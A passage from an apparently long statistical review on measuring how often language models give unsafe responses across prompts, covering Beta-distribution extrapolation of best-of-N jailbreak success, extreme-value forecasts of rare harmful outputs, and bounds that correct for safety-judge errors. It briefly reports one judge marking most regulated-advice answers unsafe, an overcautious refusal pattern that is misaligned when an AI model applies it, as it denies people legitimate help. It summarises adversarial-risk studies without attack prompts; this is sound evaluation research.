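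*Evaluating Reliability Gaps* also reports that the estimated failure probability itself increased with the number of responses. If responses are independent, sampling more of them per prompt doesn't change the expected average failure rate, though it does increase the expected share of prompts with at least one failure. A higher average after more responses therefore points to chance, a difference between the samples or a different way of calculating the rate, and isn't evidence that small samples underestimate average risk.

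The distribution of risk also depends on the settings. In Broadwater's results, the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% at a temperature of zero to about 3% at 0.8, while the rates of the other three models changed little.

### Tasks with all-or-nothing results

Benchmarks of ability often show a sharper split than Angell and colleagues found. *cua-speedrun* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra attempt 50 computer tasks five times each. The model fully succeeded in all five attempts on 42 tasks, in four attempts on two tasks, and in none on the other six.

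A smaller coding model produced more mixed results in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026). In eight runs on each of 128 tasks, it never solved 83, always solved 10 and sometimes solved the other 35. Its overall success rate was 19.5%. If every task had that probability of success on each run, we would expect only about 23 tasks with no successes.

Such results can also come from a continuum. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fitted Beta distributions, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1, to the results of 16 models that attempted 99 coding problems five times each. Both parameters were far below 1 for every model, which gives a distribution with one peak at 0 and another at 1. The density between the peaks is low but never zero, so no natural boundary separates the two kinds of problem. With only five runs per problem, a distribution of this shape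 is hard to distinguish from two groups.

Safety failures may not follow the same pattern, because a model that lacks the ability to solve a task fails every time, whereas a model that can produce a harmful response may do so only occasionally.

### A single Beta distribution

The Beta distribution has density proportional to r^(α−1)(1 − r)^(β−1), where r is prompt risk, and its mean is α/(α + β). (These α and β are unrelated to those in higher criticism.) If α is below 1, the density is highest near zero, as we expect when most prompts are nearly safe.

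Let S(m) be the share of prompts with at least one failure in m responses. Averaging (1 − r)ᵐ over the Beta distribution gives

S(m) = 1 − Γ(α + β)Γ(β + m) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + m)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not integers. For large m this is approximately

S(m) ≈ 1 − C m^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

The share of prompts that have not yet failed therefore shrinks as a power of m. Doubling the number of responses halves this share when α = 1, but halving it takes 32 times as many responses when α = 0.2.

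Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this formula to predict failures at 1,000 attempts from results at 100. They estimated α and β by maximum likelihood from the number of failures on each of 159 harmful requests. Their best method needs only α and the observed share at the smaller number of attempts:

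S(M) ≈ 1 − [1 − S(m)] (m/M)^α

For example, if 60% of requests have failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000.

Across 12 combinations of prompting method, model and judge, the Beta formula had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treated each request's observed failure rate as its true risk. The simpler method gave zero risk to any request with no failures in 100 attempts, so its prediction for 1,000 attempts could never exceed the share of requests that had already failed by 100. In one combination, the true share at 1,000 attempts was 88.6%, while the simpler method predicted 67.0% and the Beta formula predicted 82.5%.

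The accurate predictions don't prove that risks follow a Beta distribution. When Feng and colleagues tested the fit, nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. They link the poor fits to borderline test results or to too many requests with observed failure rates near 0 or 1, which suggests two peaks. With 159 requests, the test also has little power to detect a rare group, since a group making up 2% of them would contain about three.

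The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so the shape of the distribution depended strongly on the combination. Each attempt used a new random version of the prompt, so the estimated risks are averages over many wordings and may be less spread out than the risks of individual prompts.

Analysts can combine several Beta distributions if one is too restrictive. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) does this for language models that judge answers. The number of correct judgements per item had peaks at both ends, whereas a binomial distribution has only one peak. In one dataset, the error rate of a majority vote stayed about the same as more judgements were added, because extra votes could not help on items that the judges usually got wrong. The binomial model had predicted that the error rate would fall.

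### Adding prompts that never fail

Every prompt has a risk above zero under a Beta distribution, so S(m) approaches 100% as m grows. This follows from the choice of distribution and holds for any values of α and β.

Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which a share π of prompts never fails and the risks of the others follow a Beta distribution:

S(m) ≈ (1 − π)(1 − C m^(−α))

This curve levels off at 1 − π. They set out the formula but fitted only the plain Beta to their data.

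The next table compares three distributions that match both of Llama-3.1-8B's results, if we treat its greedy response as an ordinary random one. The figures are the predicted shares of requests with at least one failure.

| Distribution of risk | 1 response | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% always fail; the rest have a risk of 0.013% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 14% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
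| Single Beta (α = 0.2, β = 12.3) | 1.6% | 36% | 59% | 74% | 84% | 90% |
| 20% never fail; the rest follow a Beta (α = 0.417, β = 20.4) | 1.6% | 42% | 64% | 74% | 78% | 79% |

Results at 100 responses would easily distinguish the two-group model from the other two. The two Beta models are much closer to each other. They differ by about five percentage points at 1,000 responses and agree at 10,000, but at a million the single Beta predicts failures on 90% of requests and the other Beta model predicts 79%. If an evaluator had data only up to 10,000 responses, their prediction for a million would depend largely on which of these two models they chose.

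The successful predictions by Feng and colleagues can't settle this choice, because they extended the data only tenfold. Their remaining errors are slight evidence against a large group of requests that never fail. With such a group, a single Beta would tend to predict too many failures at large numbers of attempts. It predicted too few in nine of the 12 combinations, so there was no sign of a plateau by 1,000 attempts.

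Even if every prompt could eventually fail, this might not matter in practice, because under the single Beta in the table it would take about 120 billion responses per request for 99% of requests to fail at least once. The capture–recapture studies also showed that no finite number of responses can confirm that a share of prompts never fails.

### More variation than a binomial model allows

A beta-binomial model gives each item its own risk, drawn from a Beta distribution, and then treats the repeated runs on that item as independent. If the mean risk is μ and we write α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ, the number of failures in m runs has variance

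mμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)/(κ + 1)]

A binomial distribution with the same mean has variance mμ(1 − μ). Variation beyond this is called overdispersion, and it increases as κ decreases. With ten runs and κ = 4, the variance is 2.8 times the binomial value.

*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) adds this idea to a Rasch model, which predicts success from the difference between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. The beta-binomial version fitted much better on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon. The ranking of agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but the usual methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

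*HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, made a similar comparison between a binomial and a beta-binomial model. It scored each model by expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts results left out of the fit. The beta-binomial model scored 155 higher, with a standard error of 21. Letting vulnerabilities differ in how sharply they separated strong analysers from weak ones did not improve the predictions further.

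These results show that a binomial model in which risk depends only on ability and difficulty is too simple, but they don't show why. Some agents may have particular trouble with particular tasks, or runs on the same task may share a fault such as a server outage. With only one batch of runs per agent and task, these two explanations can produce the same distribution of results. A small κ is also compatible with either a few distinct groups or a smooth spread, because the beta-binomial model summarises the extra variation in a single number.

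### Extrapolating from the highest risks

Evaluators sometimes need only the upper end of the distribution, which contains the prompts most likely to cause harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this upper end without describing the rest of the distribution. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

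Their method has three steps.

1. Convert each prompt's risk r to a score ψ = −ln(−ln r), which increases with the risk.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score.
3. Extend the line to find Q(n), the risk that only one prompt in n exceeds.

The straight line is equivalent to a power law:

−ln Q(n) = c n^(−k)

where c and k are positive constants. Suppose that the highest risk is typically one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The logarithm of the risk has shrunk by a third, and it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The method therefore predicts a highest risk of about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

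Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal method |
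|---|---|---|
| Highest risk among the new prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen risk | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method's forecast of the highest risk was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while the log-normal method's forecast was too low in 72%.

In most of these tests, the researchers defined risk as the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which they could calculate without repeated sampling. In a smaller test, they estimated risk by sampling 100 or 500 responses per prompt and checking for the key word. The average error for the highest risk was only 0.17 powers of ten. This test included only substances for which all of the first 100 prompts had a risk below 50%.

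The second forecast in the table estimates the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a threshold such as 50%, even if no prompt in the evaluation exceeds it. This is close to what an evaluator wants from w. The threshold defines the failing group explicitly, and the group doesn't have to be a separate component.

But extreme-value extrapolation assumes that risks form a smooth continuum in the upper tail, where a rare group would matter most. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 always fails and has nothing in common with the others. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and its ten highest scores then carry no information about them. In the example above, the method would still predict a highest risk of 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, although a set of that size has a 63% chance of including a prompt that always fails.

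Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts based on ten scores are sensitive to chance, and that the evaluation may be too small to reach the true tail. They also assume that new prompts come from the same population as the tested ones.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast directly from the observed distribution of risk. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. This test was easier than a real forecast because the random split put variants of nearly every original request in both parts.

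### Looking for a plateau

An evaluator can look for a separate failing group by plotting S(m), the share of prompts that fail at least once in m responses, against m on a logarithmic scale. If such a group exists and the other prompts almost never fail, the curve rises until nearly every prompt in the group has failed, then stays flat. The height of the flat part estimates w, the group's share of all prompts.

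The evaluator doesn't need new data for each point on the curve. For a prompt with x failures in M responses, the share of all possible sets of m responses that contain at least one failure is

1 − C(M − x, m)/C(M, m)

where C counts the possible sets, as in the binomial formula. *cua-speedrun* uses the same calculation for successes. Averaging it over prompts gives S(m) for every m up to M. This also produces a smoother curve than counting failures in the order in which they occurred.

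The next table compares two populations of prompts, each with an average failure risk of about 1%. In the first, 2% of prompts fail half the time and the rest have a risk of one in 100,000. In the second, the risks all follow one Beta distribution with α = 0.005 and β = 0.5.

| Responses per prompt | Share with a failure: two groups | Share with a failure: Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
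| 10 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 11.3% | 5.4% |

The two populations look almost identical up to ten responses. Between 10 and 100, the two-group curve is nearly flat, while the Beta curve rises by about 1.1 percentage points, as it does with every tenfold increase. In a benchmark of 500 prompts, about six more prompts would fail under the Beta and probably none under the two-group model. With 100 prompts, the Beta would produce only about one new failing prompt on average, and none in roughly a third of samples. A small benchmark can therefore show a plateau even when there is no separate group.

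The first curve rises again after 1,000 responses because the background prompts begin to fail. A plateau therefore reflects a gap in the distribution of risks, and it doesn't rule out failures from prompts whose risks are too low for the evaluation to detect. If the curve is flat from 10 to 100 responses, few prompts have risks between roughly 1% and 10%, but many could have a risk of one in 100,000.

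A group can also exist without a plateau. If the failing prompts have risks from 0.1% to 100%, or the background has risks up to 1%, the two ranges can merge into one steady rise. All the prompts above some risk may still concern the same topic, but the evaluator can't learn this from the curve alone.

The plateau's height also doesn't necessarily equal the share of prompts with one common risk. In the first population, the 2% would produce almost the same plateau if half of them always failed and the other half failed 40% of the time. Failure counts for individual prompts would distinguish these cases.

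Results at a temperature of zero are a poor basis for this test because the repeated responses are nearly identical, which artificially flattens the curve. A judge with a constant false-alarm rate makes the curve keep rising even if no more prompts truly fail.

### Clusters with a technical cause

Two clear clusters in the results may reflect a fault in the test. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 on the same three-part task 100 times. The agent completed no parts in 31 runs, one part in 6, two parts in 2 and all three in 61.

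No single binomial distribution comes close to fitting this pattern. The agent completed 64% of the parts overall, so if the parts were independent and equally likely to succeed, about five runs would have no parts completed and 27 would have all three. Fitting a mixture model would give strong evidence for two components.

An earlier draft of the study attributed the failures to safety refusals and reported a refusal rate of 42%. Erdem then checked the full logs and found no refusals. The provider's servers had been overloaded, and 91 of 1,135 calls to the model had returned errors, which cut short 39 runs. The other 61 runs completed the task, so the components were real, but server errors caused the difference between them.

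More runs under the same conditions would only have made the false interpretation look more certain. The error messages revealed the cause because the logs recorded them separately from the agent's score. Evaluators who store only the final scores can't make this check.

A technical error can also occur without explaining why scores split into two groups. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports 30 agent runs with identical instructions, of which 14 received full marks and 16 received zero. Every run began with the same request to a simulated online service, which rejected it because the agent asked for page 0 and the page numbers started at 1. Because all 30 runs hit this error, it can't by itself explain the split. The difference must have arisen later, perhaps in how the agent responded to the rejection.

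The definition of failure can also create a misleading group. Broadwater's main definition counts any response that is not both safe and coherent, including gibberish. At a temperature of zero, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of its responses by this definition, but only 1.3% of its responses were harmful. Most of the other failures were gibberish. Gemma 3N E4B failed in 19.5% of its responses, and 5.4% were harmful. Almost all of its other failures were responses that should have been refusals but that the judge did not class as harmful. An analyst who fitted a mixture to the combined failure rates could find a failing group in both models, made up mostly of incoherent responses for GPT-OSS-20B and missing refusals for Gemma 3N E4B.

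## When the judge makes mistakes

The share of responses that a judge marks as unsafe can differ from θ, the share that are truly unsafe. θ is a share of responses, unlike w, which is the share of prompts in the failing group. Estimating θ is another mixture problem, in which the items are single responses, the hidden label is whether a response is truly unsafe, and the data are judges' verdicts.

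### Correcting an observed rate

A judge "flags" a response by marking it as unsafe. The judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a truly unsafe response, and its specificity is the probability that it doesn't flag a safe one. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. The observed rate r, which here means the share of responses flagged and not a prompt's risk, is

r = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

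Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 160 of the unsafe responses and 98 of the 9,800 safe ones. The observed rate is 2.58%, and 38% of the flags are false alarms.

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges. In the example, the correction gives (0.0258 − 0.01)/0.79, which is the correct 2%.

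When unsafe responses are rare, the estimate of θ depends far more on the judge's specificity than on its sensitivity. If the true share is 2%, an analyst who assumed a sensitivity of 60% instead of 80% would estimate θ at 2.7%. Assuming a specificity of 98% instead of 99% would reduce the estimate to 0.7%, and assuming 97% would make it negative. A small error in specificity has 49 times the effect of an equal error in sensitivity, because there are 49 safe responses for every unsafe one.

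Evaluators usually estimate both numbers from responses that people have labelled. With 100 safe responses, the standard error of a 99% specificity is one percentage point, which alone gives θ a standard error of about 1.2 points. Reducing θ's standard error from this source to 0.25 points takes about 2,400 safe responses.

Many studies have far fewer labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a specificity of 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, which implies a false-positive rate of 3.2%. It therefore set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. With 94 labels, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%.

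The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where the formula gave an estimate of zero or less although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

A judge's error rates measured on one model's responses may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge whether answers to exam questions were correct. For biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on one model's answers but only 1.09 on another's. A sum of 1 is no better than guessing, and the correction divides by the amount above 1, so it greatly magnifies errors when the judge is weak. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

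### Estimating error rates without true labels

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate judges' error rates from their verdicts alone. Their model gives each judge its own sensitivity and specificity, and assumes that the verdicts are conditionally independent, both among truly unsafe responses and among safe ones. For three judges with sensitivities s₁, s₂ and s₃ and false-positive rates f₁, f₂ and f₃, the probability that all three flag a response is

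θ s₁s₂s₃ + (1 − θ) f₁f₂f₃

The other seven combinations of verdicts have similar formulas. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so they give seven equations for the seven unknowns. This is the earlier case of three independent measurements and two groups, with judges in place of tests.

The EM algorithm also fits this model, and can start by treating each majority verdict as true. Each M-step updates a judge's sensitivity by summing the probabilities of being unsafe over the responses the judge flagged, then dividing by their sum over all responses. It updates specificity in the same way, using the probabilities of being safe and the responses the judge did not flag.

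*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used this method with only two language-model classifiers. With yes/no verdicts, two classifiers give three equations for five unknowns, so the verdicts alone can't determine the unknowns. The study started the algorithm from 400 human labels and added a prior that favoured accurate classifiers.

Label switching is possible here too, however many judges there are. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the labelling that agrees better with the majority votes. This is reasonable if most judges are right more often than not.

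Conditional independence is much harder to justify. Suppose no responses are unsafe, but 2% discuss violence in a harmless way. Each judge independently flags 80% of these and 1% of the rest. The verdicts then have the same distribution as if 2% of responses were unsafe and every judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Fitting the Dawid–Skene model would produce these figures even though every flag was a false alarm, and adding more judges of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

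The model can also make the opposite error. If all the judges miss a type of unsafe response, the model counts those responses as safe and overestimates every judge's sensitivity.

### Current judges share many of their errors

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) tested a commercial safety judge called Jev on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently rated 30 of them as safe. Another judge, Llama-Guard-3, confidently missed 15 of the same 30. If the two judges' errors were independent, they would have shared only about three misses.

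In a separate audit, the final human label was "harmful" for ten responses that Jev had confidently passed. Two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged only one of them. This is weak evidence about the judges, because the sample is tiny and none of the ten was labelled harmful by both human annotators.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to choose the better of two responses. On 400 general pairs the judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

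For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.56, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more such judges could never raise that above 1.8. The formula describes the uncertainty of the judges' average error rate and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The correlation could also differ for verdicts on single responses.

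Better ways of combining votes may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models classified the logical relation between pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 22 percentage points below what independent judges with the same error rates would have reached. Across four datasets, the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the corresponding gaps.

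Some newer models allow for dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models dependence between judges, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated verdicts from one judge as correlated. Each assumes a particular form of dependence, which the analyst must still justify.

### Why verdicts alone can't determine the share

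Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, asked what an analyst can learn about θ without assuming anything about how the judges' errors depend on each other. Let u be the full record of verdicts on one response. It may contain repeated verdicts from one judge, one verdict from each of several judges, or both. If q₁(u) is the probability of this record for unsafe responses and q₀(u) is its probability for safe ones, the probability over all responses is

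p(u) = (1 − θ) q₀(u) + θ q₁(u)

Only p is observable. Now suppose that q₀ and q₁ are both equal to p. Then

(1 − θ) p(u) + θ p(u) = p(u)

for every θ. The data are therefore compatible with any share of unsafe responses from 0 to 1.

In this solution, the verdicts are unrelated to whether a response is unsafe. Judges might agree perfectly because they all react to the same harmless feature, such as length. The proof holds for any number of verdicts, so asking a judge 1,000 times instead of five can't rule this out. The scores gave a lower bound on the group's size in the earlier case, where the background distribution was known and the failing distribution was unknown. Here both distributions are unknown, so there is no lower bound.

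The Dawid–Skene model avoids this problem only by assuming that judges' verdicts are independent within each group. Under that assumption, if both groups had the same distribution of verdicts, the verdicts would also be independent over all responses, so any correlation between judges would prove that there are two distinct groups. Without the assumption, the correlation could come from shared mistakes.

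Chen and colleagues also show that if a method always reports a confidence interval, and the interval includes the true θ at least 95% of the time in each of these situations, the method must therefore report the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

It seems natural to add the assumption that judges flag unsafe responses at least as often as safe ones. Chen and colleagues considered three versions:

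- Unsafe responses receive at least as many flags on average.
- For any number of flags, unsafe responses are at least as likely to reach that number.
- The ratio of q₁ to q₀ never falls as the number of flags rises.

None of these versions narrows the range, because equal distributions satisfy all three. Requiring a strict difference would hardly help, because the difference could be arbitrarily small.

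### Bounds from known limits on the errors

The range becomes narrower if evidence from outside the verdicts limits the judge's errors. Suppose that labelled responses show that the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity is at least b. The flags on unsafe responses alone account for at least aθ of all responses, so r ≥ aθ. At most, the judge flags every unsafe response and a share 1 − b of the safe ones, so r ≤ θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b). Rearranging these two inequalities gives

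(r + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ r/a

with the lower bound set to zero if it is negative and the upper bound set to 1 if it is larger. For a single yes/no verdict per response, Chen and colleagues prove that these are the narrowest possible bounds. They require no assumption about independence.

If a judge flags 2% of responses and has a sensitivity of at least 80%, the bounds depend on its specificity as follows:

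| Specificity is at least | Highest false-positive rate | Bounds on θ |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% to 2.5% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 1.0% to 2.5% |
| 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| 98% | 2% | 0% to 2.5% |

In the last row, false alarms could account for every flag. To show that any responses are unsafe, an evaluator must know that the judge's false-positive rate is below the rate at which it flags responses. A specificity of 98% is not high enough if the judge flags only 2% of responses, because it means a false-positive rate of 2%.

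An evaluator needs many labelled safe responses to show that the judge's false-positive rate is low enough. Even if the judge flags none of them as unsafe, the evaluator needs 149 to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%. These responses must also resemble the safe responses in the evaluation.

### Using the full distribution of scores

Collecting several verdicts per response can tighten the bounds if the evaluator already has limits on the judge's errors. Each response's score is then the share of its verdicts that are flags. The bounds above still hold if a is now the lowest possible average score of unsafe responses, 1 − b is the highest possible average score of safe ones, and r is the average score over all responses.

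To improve them, sort the responses from the highest score to the lowest. Let T(θ) be the sum of the scores in the top share θ, divided by the total number of responses. No group of that size can contribute more to the average score. Chen and colleagues prove that a value of θ is possible exactly when

T(θ) ≥ aθ and T(θ) ≥ r − (1 − b)(1 − θ)

The first condition means some group of size θ must have an average score of at least a. The second means the unsafe responses must be able to account for all the flags that can't be false alarms.

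For example, suppose that each response receives five verdicts, with these results:

| Flags out of five | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 96.7% |

The average score is 2%, so with a = 0.8 and b = 0.99 the simple bounds are again 1.0% and 2.5%. But the highest-scoring 2.5% of responses have an average score of only 74%. No group of that size can average the required 80%, so the upper bound falls to 2.2%. The lower bound hardly changes.

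The gain was larger in a simulation by Chen and colleagues with five verdicts and a true share of 65%. With a and b both at 0.7, the average score alone gave bounds of 38.3% and 81.2%, while the full distribution gave 47.9% and 78.4%. But the full distribution can't raise a lower bound of zero, because if safe responses could have an average score of r, false alarms could explain all the flags.

A stricter rule sometimes can. If at most 0.2% of safe responses receive five flags out of five, and 1.0% of all responses do, then θ is at least 0.8%. Reviewers can also check the flagged responses. If at least 90% of the responses with five flags are unsafe, θ is at least 0.9%.

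### The toxicity study

Chen and colleagues applied their bounds to 1,000 items where experts had labeled the response as toxic or not. The true share was 65%. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, which are now several generations old.

| Verdicts used | Observed rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
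| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |
| Number of flags only | 43.9% | 60.1% | 86.1% | 34.8% to 73.1% |

When the data record each judge's verdicts separately, the analyst can combine the tightest lower and upper bounds, 0.497 and 0.707, both from GPT-4. With only the number of flags per response, the analyst has to use the judges' average error rates, and the bounds widen to 0.348 and 0.731. A larger set of 28,194 items had only the number of flags, and its upper bound was 100%.

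These error rates came from the same 1,000 items as the observed rates, so the intervals had to include the true share. Replacing the error rates with cautious confidence limits widened the best interval to 46.8% to 74.4%.

The judges' mistakes were not independent. All three flagged the same 4.3% of the non-toxic responses, about 16 times as many as independent errors would have produced. They also all missed the same 14.2% of the toxic ones, about three times as many as expected.

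The method would work much less well for a rare subgroup than for one with a share of 65%. If 2% of responses were toxic and GPT-4 had the same error rates, it would flag 14.2% of all responses. The bounds on the toxic share would then be 1.5% and 17.9%, even if GPT-4's sensitivity and specificity were certain to be no lower than the measured values.

### Error rates of newer judges

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) gives a real example with rare failures. People rated 1,250 responses from OpenAI models in four categories of harm, and 146 of the 5,000 resulting labels (2.9%) were harmful. A judge based on GPT-5 found 70 of the 146 harmful cases (a sensitivity of 48%) and wrongly flagged 233 of the 4,854 safe ones (a false-positive rate of 4.8%). In total it flagged 6.1% of cases, more than twice the true share. If we knew only that the judge's sensitivity was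 at least 48% and its false-positive rate at most 4.8%, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 12.6%.

The precision and recall that Hu and colleagues report for another judge, DeepSeek V3.1, imply about 74 false alarms and 99 misses. Its observed rate of 2.4% was close to the true rate only because the false alarms largely offset the misses. The bounds from its error rates are about 0.9% and 7.5%.

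Other tests also show false-positive rates above 2%. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared two judges with a human audit of 185 responses. One judge wrongly flagged six safe responses and the other flagged seven, and each missed one unsafe response. The agreement figures imply that 170 of the responses were safe, which gives false-positive rates of about 3.5% and 4.1%. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested judges on conversations with AI companions and found much higher false-positive rates for some leading models.

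| Source | Judge | Share of safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 4.8% |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | Two judges | 3.5% and 4.1% |
| *AICompanionBench* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, two settings | 6% and 8% |
| *AICompanionBench* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% |
| *AICompanionBench* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% |
| *AICompanionBench* | GPT-5.4 | 26% |

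The rows come from different material, so comparing them doesn't show which judge is better. If one of these judges flagged only 2% of responses in a new evaluation, its false-positive rate there could be at most about 2%. But the evaluator wouldn't know whether the rate was 2% or nearly zero, and the lower bound depends on that rate.

Such low unsafe rates do occur. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 538 plainly worded risky questions in Chinese. Depending on the model, between 0.93% and 3.35% of the responses were unsafe, according to labels that came partly from language models. For each of these models, a judge that flagged 4% of safe responses would produce more false alarms than there were unsafe responses.

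False-positive rates also vary within a single evaluation. In the data from Hu and colleagues, the GPT-5 judge flagged 9.7% of safe cases when rating violence but 1.9% when rating sexual content. Of its 233 false positives, 143 were safe texts that contained alarming words or mentioned a sensitive subject. A mixture model fitted to such verdicts could produce a "failing group" made up of harmless prompts about violence. Correcting the overall rate with an average specificity would not remove this false group.

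### When people disagree about the truth

All these methods assume that each response is either safe or unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges and found more consistent verdicts on overt harm, such as violence, than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by marking most responses in the regulated-advice set as unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give such advice. This is partly a disagreement about what counts as safe, so labels made under one definition can't measure a judge's errors under another.

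If a response is truly ambiguous, a more accurate judge can't settle its label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) proposes calculating the result for every defensible way of labelling the ambiguous cases and reporting the full range. If 1% of responses are clearly unsafe and another 1.5% could reasonably be labelled either way, θ lies between 1% and 2.5% even when the judge makes no mistakes.

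## Study designs and reports that make the size estimable

Evaluators can measure how common dangerous prompts are without deciding whether those prompts form a group. They can choose a risk threshold t and estimate W(t), the share of prompts whose risk is at least t. W(t) has a definite value whether prompt risks fall into clusters or form a continuum, and repeated responses to the same prompts give upper and lower bounds on it.

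### Bounds on the share above a threshold

Let h(k) be the probability that a prompt with risk exactly t fails at least k times in m independent responses. The probability is higher than h(k) for riskier prompts and lower for safer ones.

For the upper bound, pick a number of failures j. Of the prompts with a risk of t or more, at least a share h(j) will fail j times or more. These prompts alone make up at least W(t)h(j) of all prompts, so

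W(t) ≤ P(at least j failures) / h(j)

With j = 1, h(1) is 1 − (1 − t)ᵐ, which gives the upper bound from the discussion of repeated responses.

For the lower bound, pick a larger number k. At most, every prompt above the threshold fails k times or more, and so does a share h(k) of the others. P(at least k failures) is therefore at most W(t) + [1 − W(t)]h(k), and rearranging gives

W(t) ≥ [P(at least k failures) − h(k)] / [1 − h(k)]

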